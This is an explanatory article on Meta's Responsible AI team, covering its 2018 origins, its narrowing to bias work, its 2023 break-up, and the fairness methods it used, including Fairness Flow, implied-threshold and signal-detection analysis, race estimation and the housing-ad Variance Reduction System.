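# Meta's Responsible AI team and its break-up in 2023

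## The team's origin, task and place in the company, 2018 to October 2023

Responsible AI (RAI) was the central team at Facebook, later renamed Meta, that worked on the fairness, harms and safety of the company's AI systems. It grew out of a five-person group formed in April 2018 and became best known for methods of measuring whether machine-learning systems treat groups of people fairly. In November 2023 Meta split up the team, moving most members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure.

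A machine-learning model is a program that learns patterns from past data and uses them to make new decisions. Facebook uses thousands of these models to order the posts in users' news feeds, select the ads each person sees and flag posts that may break the company's rules.

### Founding

In March 2018 news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked on Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, had secretly taken the personal data of tens of millions of Americans from Facebook. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) gives the fullest account of what followed inside the company. Karen Hao, a journalist, interviewed executives and current and former employees, many of whom spoke anonymously.

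Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, a director of AI, to start a team that would examine how the company's algorithms affect society. Hao calls the directive "a little vague". Quiñonero had built some of the earliest of those algorithms. He had joined from Microsoft in 2012 to work on ad targeting, and the news feed team soon wanted his methods too. From 2014 he led Applied Machine Learning, the group that put AI research into products. There he built a platform that let engineers with little AI experience train and launch a model within days. By mid-2016 more than a quarter of Facebook's engineers used it, and they had trained over a million models.

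The new group named itself the Society and AI Lab (SAIL). Its five members came from different parts of the company. One of them, the research scientist Isabel Kloumann, brought an early version of what became Fairness Flow, a tool for measuring bias in models. Other ideas went beyond bias. A former leader in the AI organisation remembered a proposal to detect comments that expressed extreme views and hide them by default, while letting users reveal them.

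The members also discussed what power the group should have. They expected to begin by writing guidelines for product teams, and hoped SAIL would eventually become a central hub that evaluated AI projects across Facebook and stopped those that broke the guidelines. There is no sign in its later history that it gained that power.

In 2020 SAIL merged with a team that worked on data privacy, and the combined group took the name Responsible AI. Sources disagree about the team's age mainly because it can be counted from SAIL's start in 2018 or from the merger. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Quiñonero took charge of Responsible AI in 2018. In a March 2021 post about fairness, Facebook (2021) wrote that it had created RAI "several years ago", which points to the earlier date, since the merger had happened only the year before. Some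 press reports give 2019, possibly because Rachad Alao joined as engineering director that April, when the group was already expanding, but Hao records no founding or renaming in that year.

### How the task narrowed to bias

SAIL had little support in its first months. Former employees told Hao that it was hard to get funding or allies for work that did not help Facebook grow, and even harder if the work might slow growth. Many of the group's ideas were not carried out.

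A political dispute led Facebook to expand the team. In late August 2018, ahead of the US midterm elections, Trump and other Republican leaders stepped up their accusations that Facebook, Google and Twitter were biased against conservatives. On 20 September Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, met Quiñonero for the first time since SAIL's creation. Zuckerberg wanted to hear what Quiñonero had learned about AI bias and how to remove it from the models that moderate content. Quiñonero left the meeting with bias as his top priority, and he got more money and a bigger team to work on it. Alao later told Hao that the leadership had been "very, very pushy" about expanding the work quickly.

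Republicans used the word "bias" to mean that Facebook took down or demoted too much conservative material. Researchers used it to mean that a model might work less well for some groups of people or discriminate against them, as when an ad system shows job openings to white users but not to minorities. Kloumann's tool compared a model's performance across groups, so it could in principle be used to examine both kinds of bias. The dispute over what fairness required in the political case came later.

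Facebook had other reasons to take up bias in 2018. Researchers had recently published prominent studies of algorithmic discrimination, including one of a system that scored Black defendants as more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same or worse offences. Quiñonero was reading this research and talking to civil rights experts. Facebook had measured almost none of its models for bias, which mattered more after the US housing department accused it of discrimination a few months later. Schroepfer also expected Congress to regulate the matter soon. The team had been interested in bias from the start, as Kloumann's tool shows, but the meeting with Zuckerberg turned bias from one of several projects into the one with funding.

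### Hao's argument about growth, and the replies

Hao set out to learn what RAI was doing about lies and hate speech on Facebook, and concluded that the team had never made them its main focus. More broadly, she argued that the team could not have done so, because serious work on these problems would have threatened the company's growth.

Facebook engineers tested each new model on a small share of users and measured the effect on engagement, meaning likes, comments, shares and other activity. If engagement fell too far, they discarded the model. Krishna Gade, who managed news feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, described this procedure to Hao. Hao argues that because people respond strongly to outrageous posts, choosing models for engagement also tends to favor controversy, misinformation and extremism.

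Facebook's own staff had found evidence of this. In an internal presentation from 2016, a researcher reported that 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's recommendation tools. A task force formed in 2017 by Chris Cox, the chief product officer, found that reducing political polarisation would mean losing some engagement. It proposed remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups, but acknowledged that some were "antigrowth". Facebook did not adopt most of them, and the task force disbanded. The Wall Street Journal had reported on the presentation and the task force before Hao wrote.

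Hao also reports that employees' reviews and pay depended on finishing projects, so they learned to drop the ones that executives resisted. A former AI researcher said his team had proposed that the ranking models stop optimizing for engagement alone for users who showed signs of depression, but the leadership hesitated. He said executives did push a project to predict suicides during live video, which needed no change to ranking and barely reduced engagement. He considered that project close to useless. Facebook disputed his account of the suicide project, and a spokesperson could find no record of the depression proposal. The researcher is a single anonymous source and did not describe himself as a member of SAIL.

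On this reading, bias was the safe assignment because reducing it could calm Republican critics and help Facebook avoid regulation without changing how it ranked posts. Even so, the team could only advise, and as of early 2021 Facebook did not require the teams that ran the news feed, ads or other products to test their models for fairness.

In November 2018 Zuckerberg published a chart showing that posts draw more engagement the closer they come to breaking Facebook's rules. He proposed a different remedy for inflammatory posts, training models to detect this "borderline content" and push it down the feed. Hao objects that a detection model needs thousands or even millions of examples before it recognises a new kind of falsehood. Until then, the posts it misses go through a ranking system that still rewards engagement.

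Facebook rejected Hao's account of its motives. A spokesperson said the company had built RAI "because it was the right thing to do" and denied that growth or expected regulation had motivated the work on bias. Facebook also said that no single team handled misinformation because the company spread the work among teams with expertise in their own parts of the platform. In an earlier interview, however, Schroepfer had told Hao that the company creates a dedicated team when a problem is important and poorly defined, and keeps that team even after product groups take on more of the work.

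Quiñonero said it was "not feasible" for RAI to study all those problems itself, and that ranking was the job of other teams. Hao checked Facebook's full list of its initiatives on misinformation, hate speech and polarisation, and found no team with a mandate to change the recommendation systems to address these problems. Quiñonero also thought that people often blamed AI unfairly, since users would spread lies and hate with or without it. He answered "I don't know" when Hao asked whether algorithms had done nothing to make matters worse.

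Yann LeCun, who had founded Facebook's research lab FAIR, responded more bluntly in tweets collected by The Next Web (2021), calling the article "full of factual errors and incorrect assumptions of ill intent". He argued that rising polarisation was peculiar to the United States and had begun before Facebook existed, and that polarisation had fallen in many countries where people used Facebook just as much. He blamed cable news and talk radio. *Social Engagement vs. Social Good*, another DeepLearning.AI summary, reports that Facebook denied obstructing efforts against disinformation and said AI had flagged about 95% of the hate speech it removed between July and September 2020. That figure covers only posts that Facebook took down, so it doesn't measure how much hate speech stayed up.

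None of these replies seriously weakens Hao's finding about the remit. Quiñonero more or less conceded it, and LeCun addressed whether Facebook causes polarisation, not what RAI had permission to work on. Hao's claim about motive is less secure, because she infers it from the timing of Zuckerberg's meeting, the fate of other projects and the testimony of people who had often lost the internal arguments. An executive who sincerely cared about discrimination might have made the same decision in September 2018, though it would still have lost the company little engagement.

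### The five pillars

Three months after Hao's article, the company set out what it meant by responsible AI. Facebook (2021), in a post of 22 June, organised the work under five "pillars", drawing heavily on principles from a European Commission expert group and from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries:

- Privacy & Security
- Fairness & Inclusion
- Robustness & Safety
- Transparency & Control
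- Accountability & Governance

The pillars covered the whole company, and other teams did much of the work under them. Privacy, for instance, relied mainly on a company-wide review process. RAI's own contributions were Fairness Flow, a framework for judging a product's progress on fairness, a standard way of documenting models, and the beginnings of a procedure for assessing the impact of AI systems. Misinformation had no pillar. News feed ranking came up mostly under transparency, where Facebook described tools that showed users why they saw a post or let them turn off personalised ranking.

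The wording also indicates that RAI still worked by persuasion, three years after SAIL's members had imagined a hub that could halt a project. Product teams inside Facebook's AI organisation were starting to put RAI's fairness framework into their goals, and the company aimed "to eventually require similar goals" everywhere else. Facebook hoped that the new impact assessment would "complement" existing reviews of product launches.

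### Out of the AI organisation

Quiñonero left Facebook in 2021. Paul's *A Top Facebook AI Researcher Departs After Almost a Decade* quotes his farewell message, in which he took some pride in RAI's standing as "one of the core groups in the AI org". The AI organisation was restructured within a year.

On 2 June 2022 the company announced that it would break up its central AI organisation and give product groups ownership of their AI systems. Meta (2022) credited the plan to Jerome Pesenti, the head of AI, who had concluded that centralisation gave his organisation leverage in some areas but made it hard to integrate its work deeply into products. Pesenti was to leave in mid-June, after more than four years. The teams that built AI for recommendations, ads and user protection moved to product engineering. FAIR and the augmented reality team went to Reality Labs, Meta's hardware and virtual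 reality division. RAI joined a team called Social Impact.

The stated reason makes sense for engineers who build ranking or ad models, since the move put them beside the people who used their work. It fits RAI less well, because moving to Social Impact took the team further from the engineers it needed to persuade. The product teams that had started to adopt its fairness goals in 2021 had belonged to the AI organisation and were now in other divisions. Meta gave no separate explanation for sending RAI to Social Impact.

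In September 2022, Meta disbanded a separate team with a similar name, the Responsible Innovation team, which it had formed in 2018 and which had about two dozen members (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). That team ran workshops and office hours to help product teams foresee harms from any kind of product, whereas RAI built measurements and documentation specifically for AI systems.

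### Compliance, layoffs and slow releases

Under Esteban Arcaute, its director by January 2023, RAI turned towards legal compliance. In a progress report that Arcaute signed that month, Meta (2023) still described the team's official mission as ensuring that AI at Meta "benefits people and society". But a central item in the report was a system for distributing housing ads more evenly, which Meta had designed as part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice. One of Arcaute's three co-signatories was a deputy general counsel. Legal duties may have given the team more influence over product groups than guidelines had, since a product manager can reject advice more easily than the terms of a settlement. They also gave outside authorities more say in what the team worked on.

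Then came the layoffs of 2023. Business Insider reported that October that the cuts had left RAI "a shell of a team".

The people who remained still depended on other teams to release anything, and this could be slow, as it was with system cards. A system card is a public description of how an AI system works, such as the one that ranks a feed. The better-known model card documents a single model, but a feed ranking system usually combines several. In June 2021 Facebook already hoped to turn its internal documentation into explanations for users, but eighteen months later Meta was still calling its system card tool a prototype. The company eventually released more than 20 cards, but only after long negotiations between RAI and other teams. Some friction was probably unavoidable, because the facts in a card belong to the team that runs the product, and Facebook had said in 2021 that it wanted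 to explain its models without revealing trade secrets. RAI could draft a description but couldn't make a product team approve it.

As late as October 2023, Meta (2023) wrote in its response to the UK government's AI Safety Summit that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team".

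## How the team measured fairness

After Zuckerberg made bias the priority in 2018, the team needed a way to find it. A model can look accurate overall and still fail a small group of users, because their cases barely affect the average. RAI used Fairness Flow, which grew out of the tool Kloumann had brought to SAIL. To judge the results, it used a method that it published in March 2021.

### Fairness Flow

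Facebook announced Fairness Flow on 2 May 2018, within weeks of SAIL's founding. According to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*, Facebook first tested the tool on the algorithm that matched job seekers with companies looking to hire.

Facebook's *How we’re using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021) describes the core of the tool as a Python library. To test a model, an engineer supplies its predictions, the correct answers, the group each case belongs to, such as an age band or gender, and sampling weights, which correct for kinds of cases that the sample over-represents. The engineer also specifies the type of model and the metrics to calculate. Fairness Flow splits the data by group and counts the examples in each one. It then measures how accurately the model classifies or ranks them and checks whether the predictions are systematically too high or too low. The engineer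 gets a report with these figures, their statistical confidence and a guide to interpreting them, and can store the figures in a database to track them over time.

A gap between groups may come from too little training data, missing information about one group, or a real difference in behaviour, so it does not prove that a model is unfair. The product team has to find out which cause applies.

Hao reports that the tool's guidelines listed four definitions of a fair model, and that engineers could choose the one that suited their purpose. Under one of the two she describes, a speech-recognition model is fair if it recognises all accents equally well. Under the other, it is fair if it reaches a minimum accuracy for every accent. A model that gets 97% of words right in one accent and 92% in another would be unfair under the first definition but fair under the second if the minimum were 90%.

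*Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, completed by the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax in July 2020, describes two early applications. The camera in Portal, Facebook's video-calling device, tracked people of some genders and skin tones less well than others. Engineers used the team's guidelines to build more representative test data and improved the tracking. During India's 2019 general election, Facebook used a model to pick out political posts for human reviewers, and ran Fairness Flow to check its accuracy across Indian languages and regions. If the model had underestimated the risk in one language, Facebook would have assigned too few reviewers to posts in that language. Facebook supplied both examples, and the auditors said they could not judge how well the pilots worked because the work was new and they had not seen all the details.

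### Separating value choices from measurement

*Fairness On The Ground* (2021), by Bakalar, Barreto, Quiñonero, Kloumann and twelve others, explains the reasoning behind the measurements. It sorts questions about fairness into three levels. Product questions concern what a product is for and how it should balance people's interests. Policy questions concern the rules, such as whether a ban on harassment covers the abuse that a particular minority faces. Implementation questions concern whether models and human labellers apply the rules as intended.

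The division is meant to send each problem to someone who can fix it. Engineers can retrain a poor model, and policy staff can widen a narrow rule, but only a product's leaders can change its goals. RAI's statistics covered only implementation, so if a model passes its tests and people still have good reason to complain, the fault probably lies in the rule or the product.

### The threshold rule

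The simplest systems give each case a score and act on every case above a cut-off, t. A moderation system, for example, might remove every post that scores above t for bullying. Let FP(t) be the number of false positives at that cut-off, FN(t) the number of false negatives, and c the cost ratio, meaning how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. The total cost is

cost(t) = FP(t) + c FN(t)

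Suppose engineers raise the cut-off slightly. The system stops acting on the cases that sat right at it. Call the share of those cases that are truly positive p. The change removes false positives in proportion to 1 − p and adds false negatives in proportion to p, each of which counts c times. In calculus terms, with f(t) as the density of cases at the cut-off, the expected cost is lowest where

−f(t)(1 − p) + c f(t) p = 0

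The density cancels, which leaves

p = 1/(1 + c)

This p is the implied threshold. The result holds as long as higher scores go with a higher chance of being positive. Because f(t) drops out, the best threshold depends only on the cost ratio, not on how common positive cases are in a group or how the group's scores are spread.

Bakalar and colleagues illustrate the rule with a doctor deciding which patients should receive chemotherapy. A false positive is a healthy patient who gets chemotherapy, and a false negative is a cancer left untreated. The doctor consults experts and judges an untreated cancer to be four times as bad, so c = 4 and the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, for both sexes.

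| Chance of cancer | Women: healthy / with cancer | Men: healthy / with cancer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | Don't treat |
| 1 in 6 | 5 / 1 | 10 / 2 | Don't treat |
| 1 in 4 | 6 / 2 | 3 / 1 | Treat |
| 1 in 2 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 3 | Treat |

Catching one cancer counts as much as avoiding four needless treatments. Treating the women with a one-in-six risk would mean five needless treatments for one cancer caught, so the doctor leaves them untreated. Treating the women with a one-in-four risk means six needless treatments for two cancers caught, which count as eight, so the doctor treats them. The men's numbers are different but lead to the same decision in every row.

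The results still look unequal. This cancer affects 26% of the women and 22% of the men, and more of the men fall into the low-risk categories. The doctor leaves 22% of the women's cancers untreated (two of nine) and 43% of the men's (three of seven).

### Why the authors reject equal error rates as a default

A popular fairness criterion in the research literature would require the doctor to close that gap. Bakalar and colleagues object that this would mean treating more men, fewer women or both. If the doctor also treated the men with a one-in-six risk, two more men with cancer would get treatment, but ten healthy men would go through chemotherapy. By the doctor's own weights, that would leave men worse off. Treating fewer women would harm women without helping any men.

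In content moderation, a wrongful removal mainly hurts the person who posted, while a missed case of bullying hurts those who see it. If group A posts more bullying than group B, equalizing error rates would usually require a more lenient threshold for A, which amounts to deciding that bullying matters less when it comes from A. The authors dismiss the simpler idea of removing the same share of posts from every group, because it ignores how much bullying each group posts.

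Error rates also depend on how many easy cases a group has, which has no bearing on fairness. A group's false positive rate is the share of its harmless posts that the system flags. If its members write "Happy birthday!" more often, the rate falls, even though the system treats their borderline posts the same as before.

Bad actors could exploit a requirement that the system miss the same share of bullying posts from every group. In a hypothetical example, a group publishes 100 bullying posts and the system misses 20, the same 20% rate as for everyone else. Its members then add 100 crude insults, all of which the system catches, so the group's miss rate drops to 10%. To bring the rate back to 20%, the system would have to miss 40 of the 200 posts, letting through twice as many of the subtler attacks.

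The paper allows different thresholds for two groups when errors harm one group more. If the cancer were more aggressive in women, a missed case would harm women more, and the doctor should treat them at a lower level of risk. That would widen the gap in miss rates further. Under the paper's rule, people who decide that errors are equally harmful for two groups should apply the same implied threshold to both.

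This argument against forcing error rates to match is convincing, but it assumes the risk scores are accurate. The test might be worse at detecting cancer in men because its developers studied mostly women. The doctor could apply the same threshold to both sexes and never learn of the problem, whereas a gap in miss rates would at least give a reason to look for it. Fairness Flow partly addresses this weakness because it also reports accuracy for each group. The authors also recommend tracing a measured gap to its cause, such as missing data, rather than adjusting the model until the gap disappears.

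### What people still have to decide

People have to choose the formula's cost ratio. In the paper's spam-filter example, a platform considers a wrongly hidden post ten times worse than a piece of spam that gets through. Then c = 0.1, and the filter should hide only posts with at least a 91% chance of being spam. Another platform could reasonably choose a different ratio. People also decide which groups to compare, whether an error harms each group equally, and what counts as spam or bullying.

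When nobody has chosen a ratio, analysts can infer one from a system's decisions with c = (1 − p)/p. If a doctor treated women whose risk was at least one in four and men whose risk was at least one in six, the implied ratios would be 3 for women and 5 for men. The doctor would be acting as if a missed cancer mattered more in a man. Somebody may have intended that, or the doctor may be overestimating men's risk.

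Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, thought this kind of test could excuse too much. In VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient*, he suggested that by Facebook's standards it might be fair to show technology jobs mainly to men if mostly men clicked on the ads. Bakalar and colleagues could answer that whether to predict clicks at all is a question for the product level. That answer is reasonable mathematically, but it only helps if someone at the product level considers the question.

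### Estimating the threshold for a model

For a model that detects bullying, the implied threshold is the real probability that a post scoring exactly at the cut-off is bullying. If 60% of posts that score 0.8 are bullying, a cut-off of 0.8 gives an implied threshold of 60%. The cut-off and the implied threshold are equal only when the model is calibrated, meaning that its scores match the real probabilities.

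Almost no post scores exactly at the cut-off, so analysts have to use posts near it. A plain average of those posts is usually too low. Bullying is rare and low scores are common, so most posts in any window around the cut-off score near the bottom of that window.

The team instead fitted a straight line to the posts within a distance h on either side of the cut-off:

Y = β₀ + β₁(s − t) + error

Here s is a post's score, and Y is 1 if the post is bullying and 0 if not. Each post gets the weight [1 − (|s − t|/h)³]³, which is 1 at the cut-off and shrinks to zero at the edges of the window. The intercept β₀ is the line's height at the cut-off and estimates the implied threshold. The authors called it the "prevalence at the threshold". If it differs between two groups by more than chance would explain, the system gives priority to errors that affect one of them.

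### Estimating the threshold for human labellers

All of this assumes that the labels are right. People supply most labels for bullying, and a model trained on prejudiced labels will reproduce the prejudice. To check for this, experts relabel a subset of posts, and the team treats the experts' labels as correct.

Labellers give only a yes or no, not a score, so the team had no cut-off to examine. It borrowed signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s and researchers have since applied to radar operators and medical diagnosis. The theory assumes that a labeller forms an impression of how bad a post is, the "signal", and reports the post when the signal passes a personal threshold t. Signals from harmless posts follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. Signals from violating posts follow a curve of the same width centred on d′ ("dee-prime").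 The larger d′ is, the more easily the labeller can tell the two kinds of post apart.

Write Φ for the share of the standard bell curve below a given point, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Then FPR = 1 − Φ(t) and FNR = Φ(t − d′). Turning these round gives both unknowns:

t = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR)

d′ = t − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

If q is the prevalence, the share of posts that break the rule, Bayes' rule gives the cost ratio that would explain the labeller's decisions:

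c = ((1 − q)/q) × exp(d′²/2 − t d′)

The implied threshold is again 1/(1 + c).

A constructed example shows what this adds to the raw error rates. Suppose 10% of the posts from each of two groups are bullying, and labellers make these errors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 10% |
| t | 1.64 | 1.28 |
| d′ | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Cost ratio c | about 3.3 | 9 |
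| Implied threshold | about 23% | 10% |

It is hard to tell from the error rates alone which group is treated worse, since labellers miss more bullying from A and wrongly report more harmless posts from B. The values of d′ are close, so labellers can tell bullying from harmless posts about equally well in both groups. The main difference is that they report a post from B once it has a 10% chance of being bullying, but a post from A only at about 23%. They are holding B to a harsher standard unless someone has decided that missing bullying from B is nearly three times as harmful as missing it from A.

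### Limits and missing data

Two bell curves cannot describe every task. If posts fall into three clusters, such as clearly harmless, clearly abusive and ambiguous, the estimated threshold will be wrong. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because the posts may be difficult or the labellers may care too little about a group to take their time. The experts can be biased too. Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told VentureBeat that Facebook compared labels with a single version of the truth, although labellers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo might disagree about what is accurate.

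The method also covers only yes-or-no decisions. That leaves out much of what Facebook does, since a news feed ranks posts and then learns from how people respond. Bakalar and colleagues wrote that no best practice yet existed for more complex systems, and that testing models one at a time could miss problems that arise when they interact. Facebook (2021), in a summary of the paper published the same day as Hao's article, wrote that RAI had applied its approaches to "an initial set" of systems.

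Facebook often did not know which demographic groups its users belonged to, and this was the most basic obstacle to measuring fairness. It might ask for age and gender, but it rarely collected or inferred race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The team admitted that in some cases it had been unable to run an analysis at all. Collecting the data raises privacy concerns and forces people into fixed categories. Estimating the data, as Meta later did for race in ad delivery, adds errors that could distort the measurements.

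Another way around the problem is to test models on volunteers. In 2021 Facebook released Casual Conversations, a set of more than 45,000 videos for checking vision and audio models across ages, genders, skin tones and lighting conditions, according to Meta's January 2023 progress report. A second version followed in 2023. Austin, the company's vice president for civil rights, described it as public and "consent-driven" in *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress*. In August 2023 Meta added FACET, a test set of more than 30,000 images showing 50,000 people. Axios' *Meta releases tool to detect computer vision bias* (2023) reports that experts had tagged them for traits such as perceived gender and skin tone. Researchers can use datasets like these to check whether a camera loses track of people with dark skin, but not whether a moderation system is harsher on posts by Muslims, because that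 depends on knowing who wrote the posts.

### Use inside the company

At the time of the 2020 audit, Fairness Flow was a voluntary pilot that engineers had used only a limited number of times. By March 2021 it was open to product teams across Facebook but still optional. Facebook said it aimed to require "comprehensive fairness assessments over time", once it had tools and procedures that suited more kinds of products. Instagram had gone further than most, with its Equity team adding model cards, each with a Fairness Flow assessment, to content moderation models. The team wanted every Instagram model to have a card by the end of 2022.

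When fairness testing is optional, teams have to fit it around their other work. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 people who built recommendation systems at seven large technology companies in 2022, and found that they struggled to make time for fairness. The study does not name the companies, so it describes the industry and not Meta in particular.

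Facebook also did not enforce the guidelines on which definition of fairness to use. Hao gives the example of staff under Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, who from 2016 reviewed misinformation models to make sure they did not affect conservatives disproportionately. They grouped users who engaged with conservative pages and posts, then checked how a model would affect them. A former researcher told Hao that one model for detecting medical misinformation had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns, but Kaplan's staff blocked it until the researchers made it affect conservatives and liberals equally. The researcher said a model changed in that way would have had "literally no impact on the actual problem".

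By contrast, a case study in RAI's Fairness Flow documentation explained that if conservatives post a larger share of misinformation, a fair model should flag a larger share of their posts, and that the same applies to liberals. This follows from the threshold rule, because a system that flagged both sides equally would have to demand stronger evidence against the side that posts more falsehoods. The approach is weakest in how it decides what is false. The documentation relied on "public consensus", which a conservative who thinks the fact-checkers are biased will not accept. Checking labels against experts would help only if both sides trusted the experts.

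A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied a pattern of such behaviour. He said that the cases reported in other newspapers were individual instances that the press had mischaracterised, and declined to comment on the record about the retraining of misinformation models. The story of the medical model therefore rests on one anonymous source. MIT Technology Review corrected a line that had wrongly suggested Kaplan used Fairness Flow, but maintained that members of his team had asked for models to be retrained in ways that contradicted RAI's guidelines. RAI wrote the documentation after these reviews had begun, and many of the incidents happened before Facebook adopted the tool, so Kaplan's staff were not necessarily ignoring guidance that existed at the time.

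In 2020 the auditors, Relman Colfax, had urged Facebook to end the voluntary approach. They said it should require every team that built models to follow guidance on bias, should test existing models regularly and should make training on AI bias compulsory. In November 2021 Meta (2021) still listed mandatory testing and training as "Under Evaluation".

It is unclear whether Meta ever made testing mandatory. The 2021 list had eight actions under evaluation and two that Meta had declined. By 2023, according to Austin, three were under evaluation and Meta had declined six, but he did not identify them in his update, so Meta may have adopted mandatory testing, rejected it or left it undecided. More than 50,000 employees had by then taken a general civil rights course, but the auditors had asked for training in AI bias.

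## Estimating race and changing who sees housing ads

Meta did not know its users' race, so it could not check whether its products worked differently for Black, Hispanic and white Americans. In *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, Austin (2021) acknowledged that some people reported fewer opportunities on Meta's platforms and that the company lacked the data to find out why.

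To get around the problem, Meta tried estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes, and asking volunteers for their race while encrypting the answers. *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) described this work in November 2021, when Meta was still piloting it. Rachad Alao was RAI's engineering director.

### Estimating race from surnames and ZIP codes

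The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) for datasets in which people have not stated their race. The method combines two sets of US census figures, the racial make-up of people with a given surname and the places where each racial group lives:

P(race | surname, ZIP) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(ZIP | race)

In a constructed example with only two groups, 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. A certain ZIP code is home to 0.03% of all Black Americans and 0.01% of all white Americans. For someone with that surname in that ZIP code, the two products are 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006. The probability that the person is Black is 0.012/0.018, or 67%.

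Meta assigns people to a group when the probability reaches 50%, so it would count this person as Black, although a third of the people with the same name and ZIP code would be white. Such errors may not cancel out across a large audience. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) showed that this assumption is false in the United States and biases the estimates for minority subpopulations.

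Meta also wanted to avoid keeping a record of anyone's estimated race. When it measures an ad's audience, it collects viewers' surnames and ZIP codes in batches, converts each batch into totals by race, adds random noise to the totals and clears the batch. The noise provides differential privacy, which makes it hard to work out one person's estimated race by comparing totals with and without that person.

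### The Instagram survey

In July 2022, some Instagram users in the United States began to see a notice inviting them to state their race or ethnicity. RAI ran the survey with Instagram's Equity team and the Civil Rights team. RAI also worked with the privacy company Oasis Labs to adapt the encryption method, secure multiparty computation, as Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) explains.

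People who clicked on the notice went to a site run by the pollster YouGov, which saw their answers and a random number but not their Instagram accounts. Meta knew which account each number belonged to but never saw the answers. YouGov split every answer into pieces that were meaningless on their own and sent them to different institutions, including Northeastern University, Texas Southern University and the University of Central Florida. As a simplified example, it might split a 1, for "yes", into 58, −31 and −26. These add up to 1, but anyone who holds only one or two of them learns nothing about the answer.

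To test a model, Meta sent the institutions its encrypted results for everyone who had answered. The institutions calculated the total for one racial group, added noise and returned only that total. With enough volunteers, Meta could find out whether posts by Black users reached fewer people than posts by white users, without learning which users were Black. This method would avoid BISG's errors, but it only covers people who answer, and they may differ from those who don't. Meta promised not to use individual answers in its ads system, so it relied on BISG when it had to change how it delivered housing ads.

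### The housing case

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 and charged it with discrimination the following March. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the case, and the two sides negotiated for three years. The Department of Justice sued Meta and filed a settlement on the same day, 21 June 2022. The court approved the settlement on 27 June.

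Under a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Meta had already stopped letting housing advertisers choose their audience by age, gender or ZIP code. But advertisers only decide who is eligible to see an ad. Meta's algorithms then pick who sees it, partly by predicting who will click. Outside researchers had found that this step could skew an audience by race and sex even when the advertiser's choices were neutral. The government alleged that these algorithms relied in part on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's online summary of the case.

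Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed but a trivial sum for the company. The changes to its ads system mattered far more. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found people who resembled their existing customers. Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), to make the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who see a housing ad closer to the mix among people eligible to see it. The two sides had until December to agree on how close the two had to be. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the government could pursue its case again. They agreed, and Meta launched VRS for housing ads in the United States on 9 January 2023.

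### How VRS works

To estimate who could have seen the ad, VRS first samples people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. People who use the platforms more have more chances to see the ad, so VRS weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that period. A group's share of this weighted total is its eligible ratio. Its delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions, or the times Meta has shown the ad.

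The variance is half the sum of the gaps between the two ratios:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of impressions and women 60%. The variance is ½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those impressions twice, once as a surplus for women and once as a shortage for men. For race, the calculation covers four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else.

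VRS closes the gap by changing the ad's chances in Meta's auctions. Each time a space opens in someone's feed, ads compete for it, and the one with the highest total wins. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, write the total with VRS as

total = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality score

Here the bid already accounts for how likely the person is to click. A housing ad with a bid of 4 and a quality score of 2 has a total of 6, so it loses to an ad with a total of 7. Multiplying its bid by 1.5 would raise its total to 8, and it would win.

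A machine-learning model called a controller determines when to apply a multiplier. It receives a numerical summary of the person's past behaviour on the platform and information on which groups have so far seen the ad too little or too much, but not anyone's sex or race. Engineers trained it in a simulation to identify which behaviour summaries tended to go with impressions that narrowed the gap. VRS has one controller for sex and another for race, and it raises the bid only if both controllers indicate an increase. The version that performed best in tests lowers the bid in all other cases.

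This design keeps race out of the controller's inputs, but it can work only if people's behaviour is correlated with their sex and race. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) says the summaries probably have "some correlation" with these traits, even though engineers removed inputs describing these traits directly.

VRS measures the audience again after a fixed number of impressions and adjusts its strategy. If it did so every 15 impressions, it could adjust 1,000 times for an ad with 15,000 impressions but only ten times for an ad with 150. More frequent measurements would help small ads but weaken the privacy protection, because each batch would contain fewer people.

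In a two-week trial on real ads, VRS cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by 76% for gender and by 54% for race.

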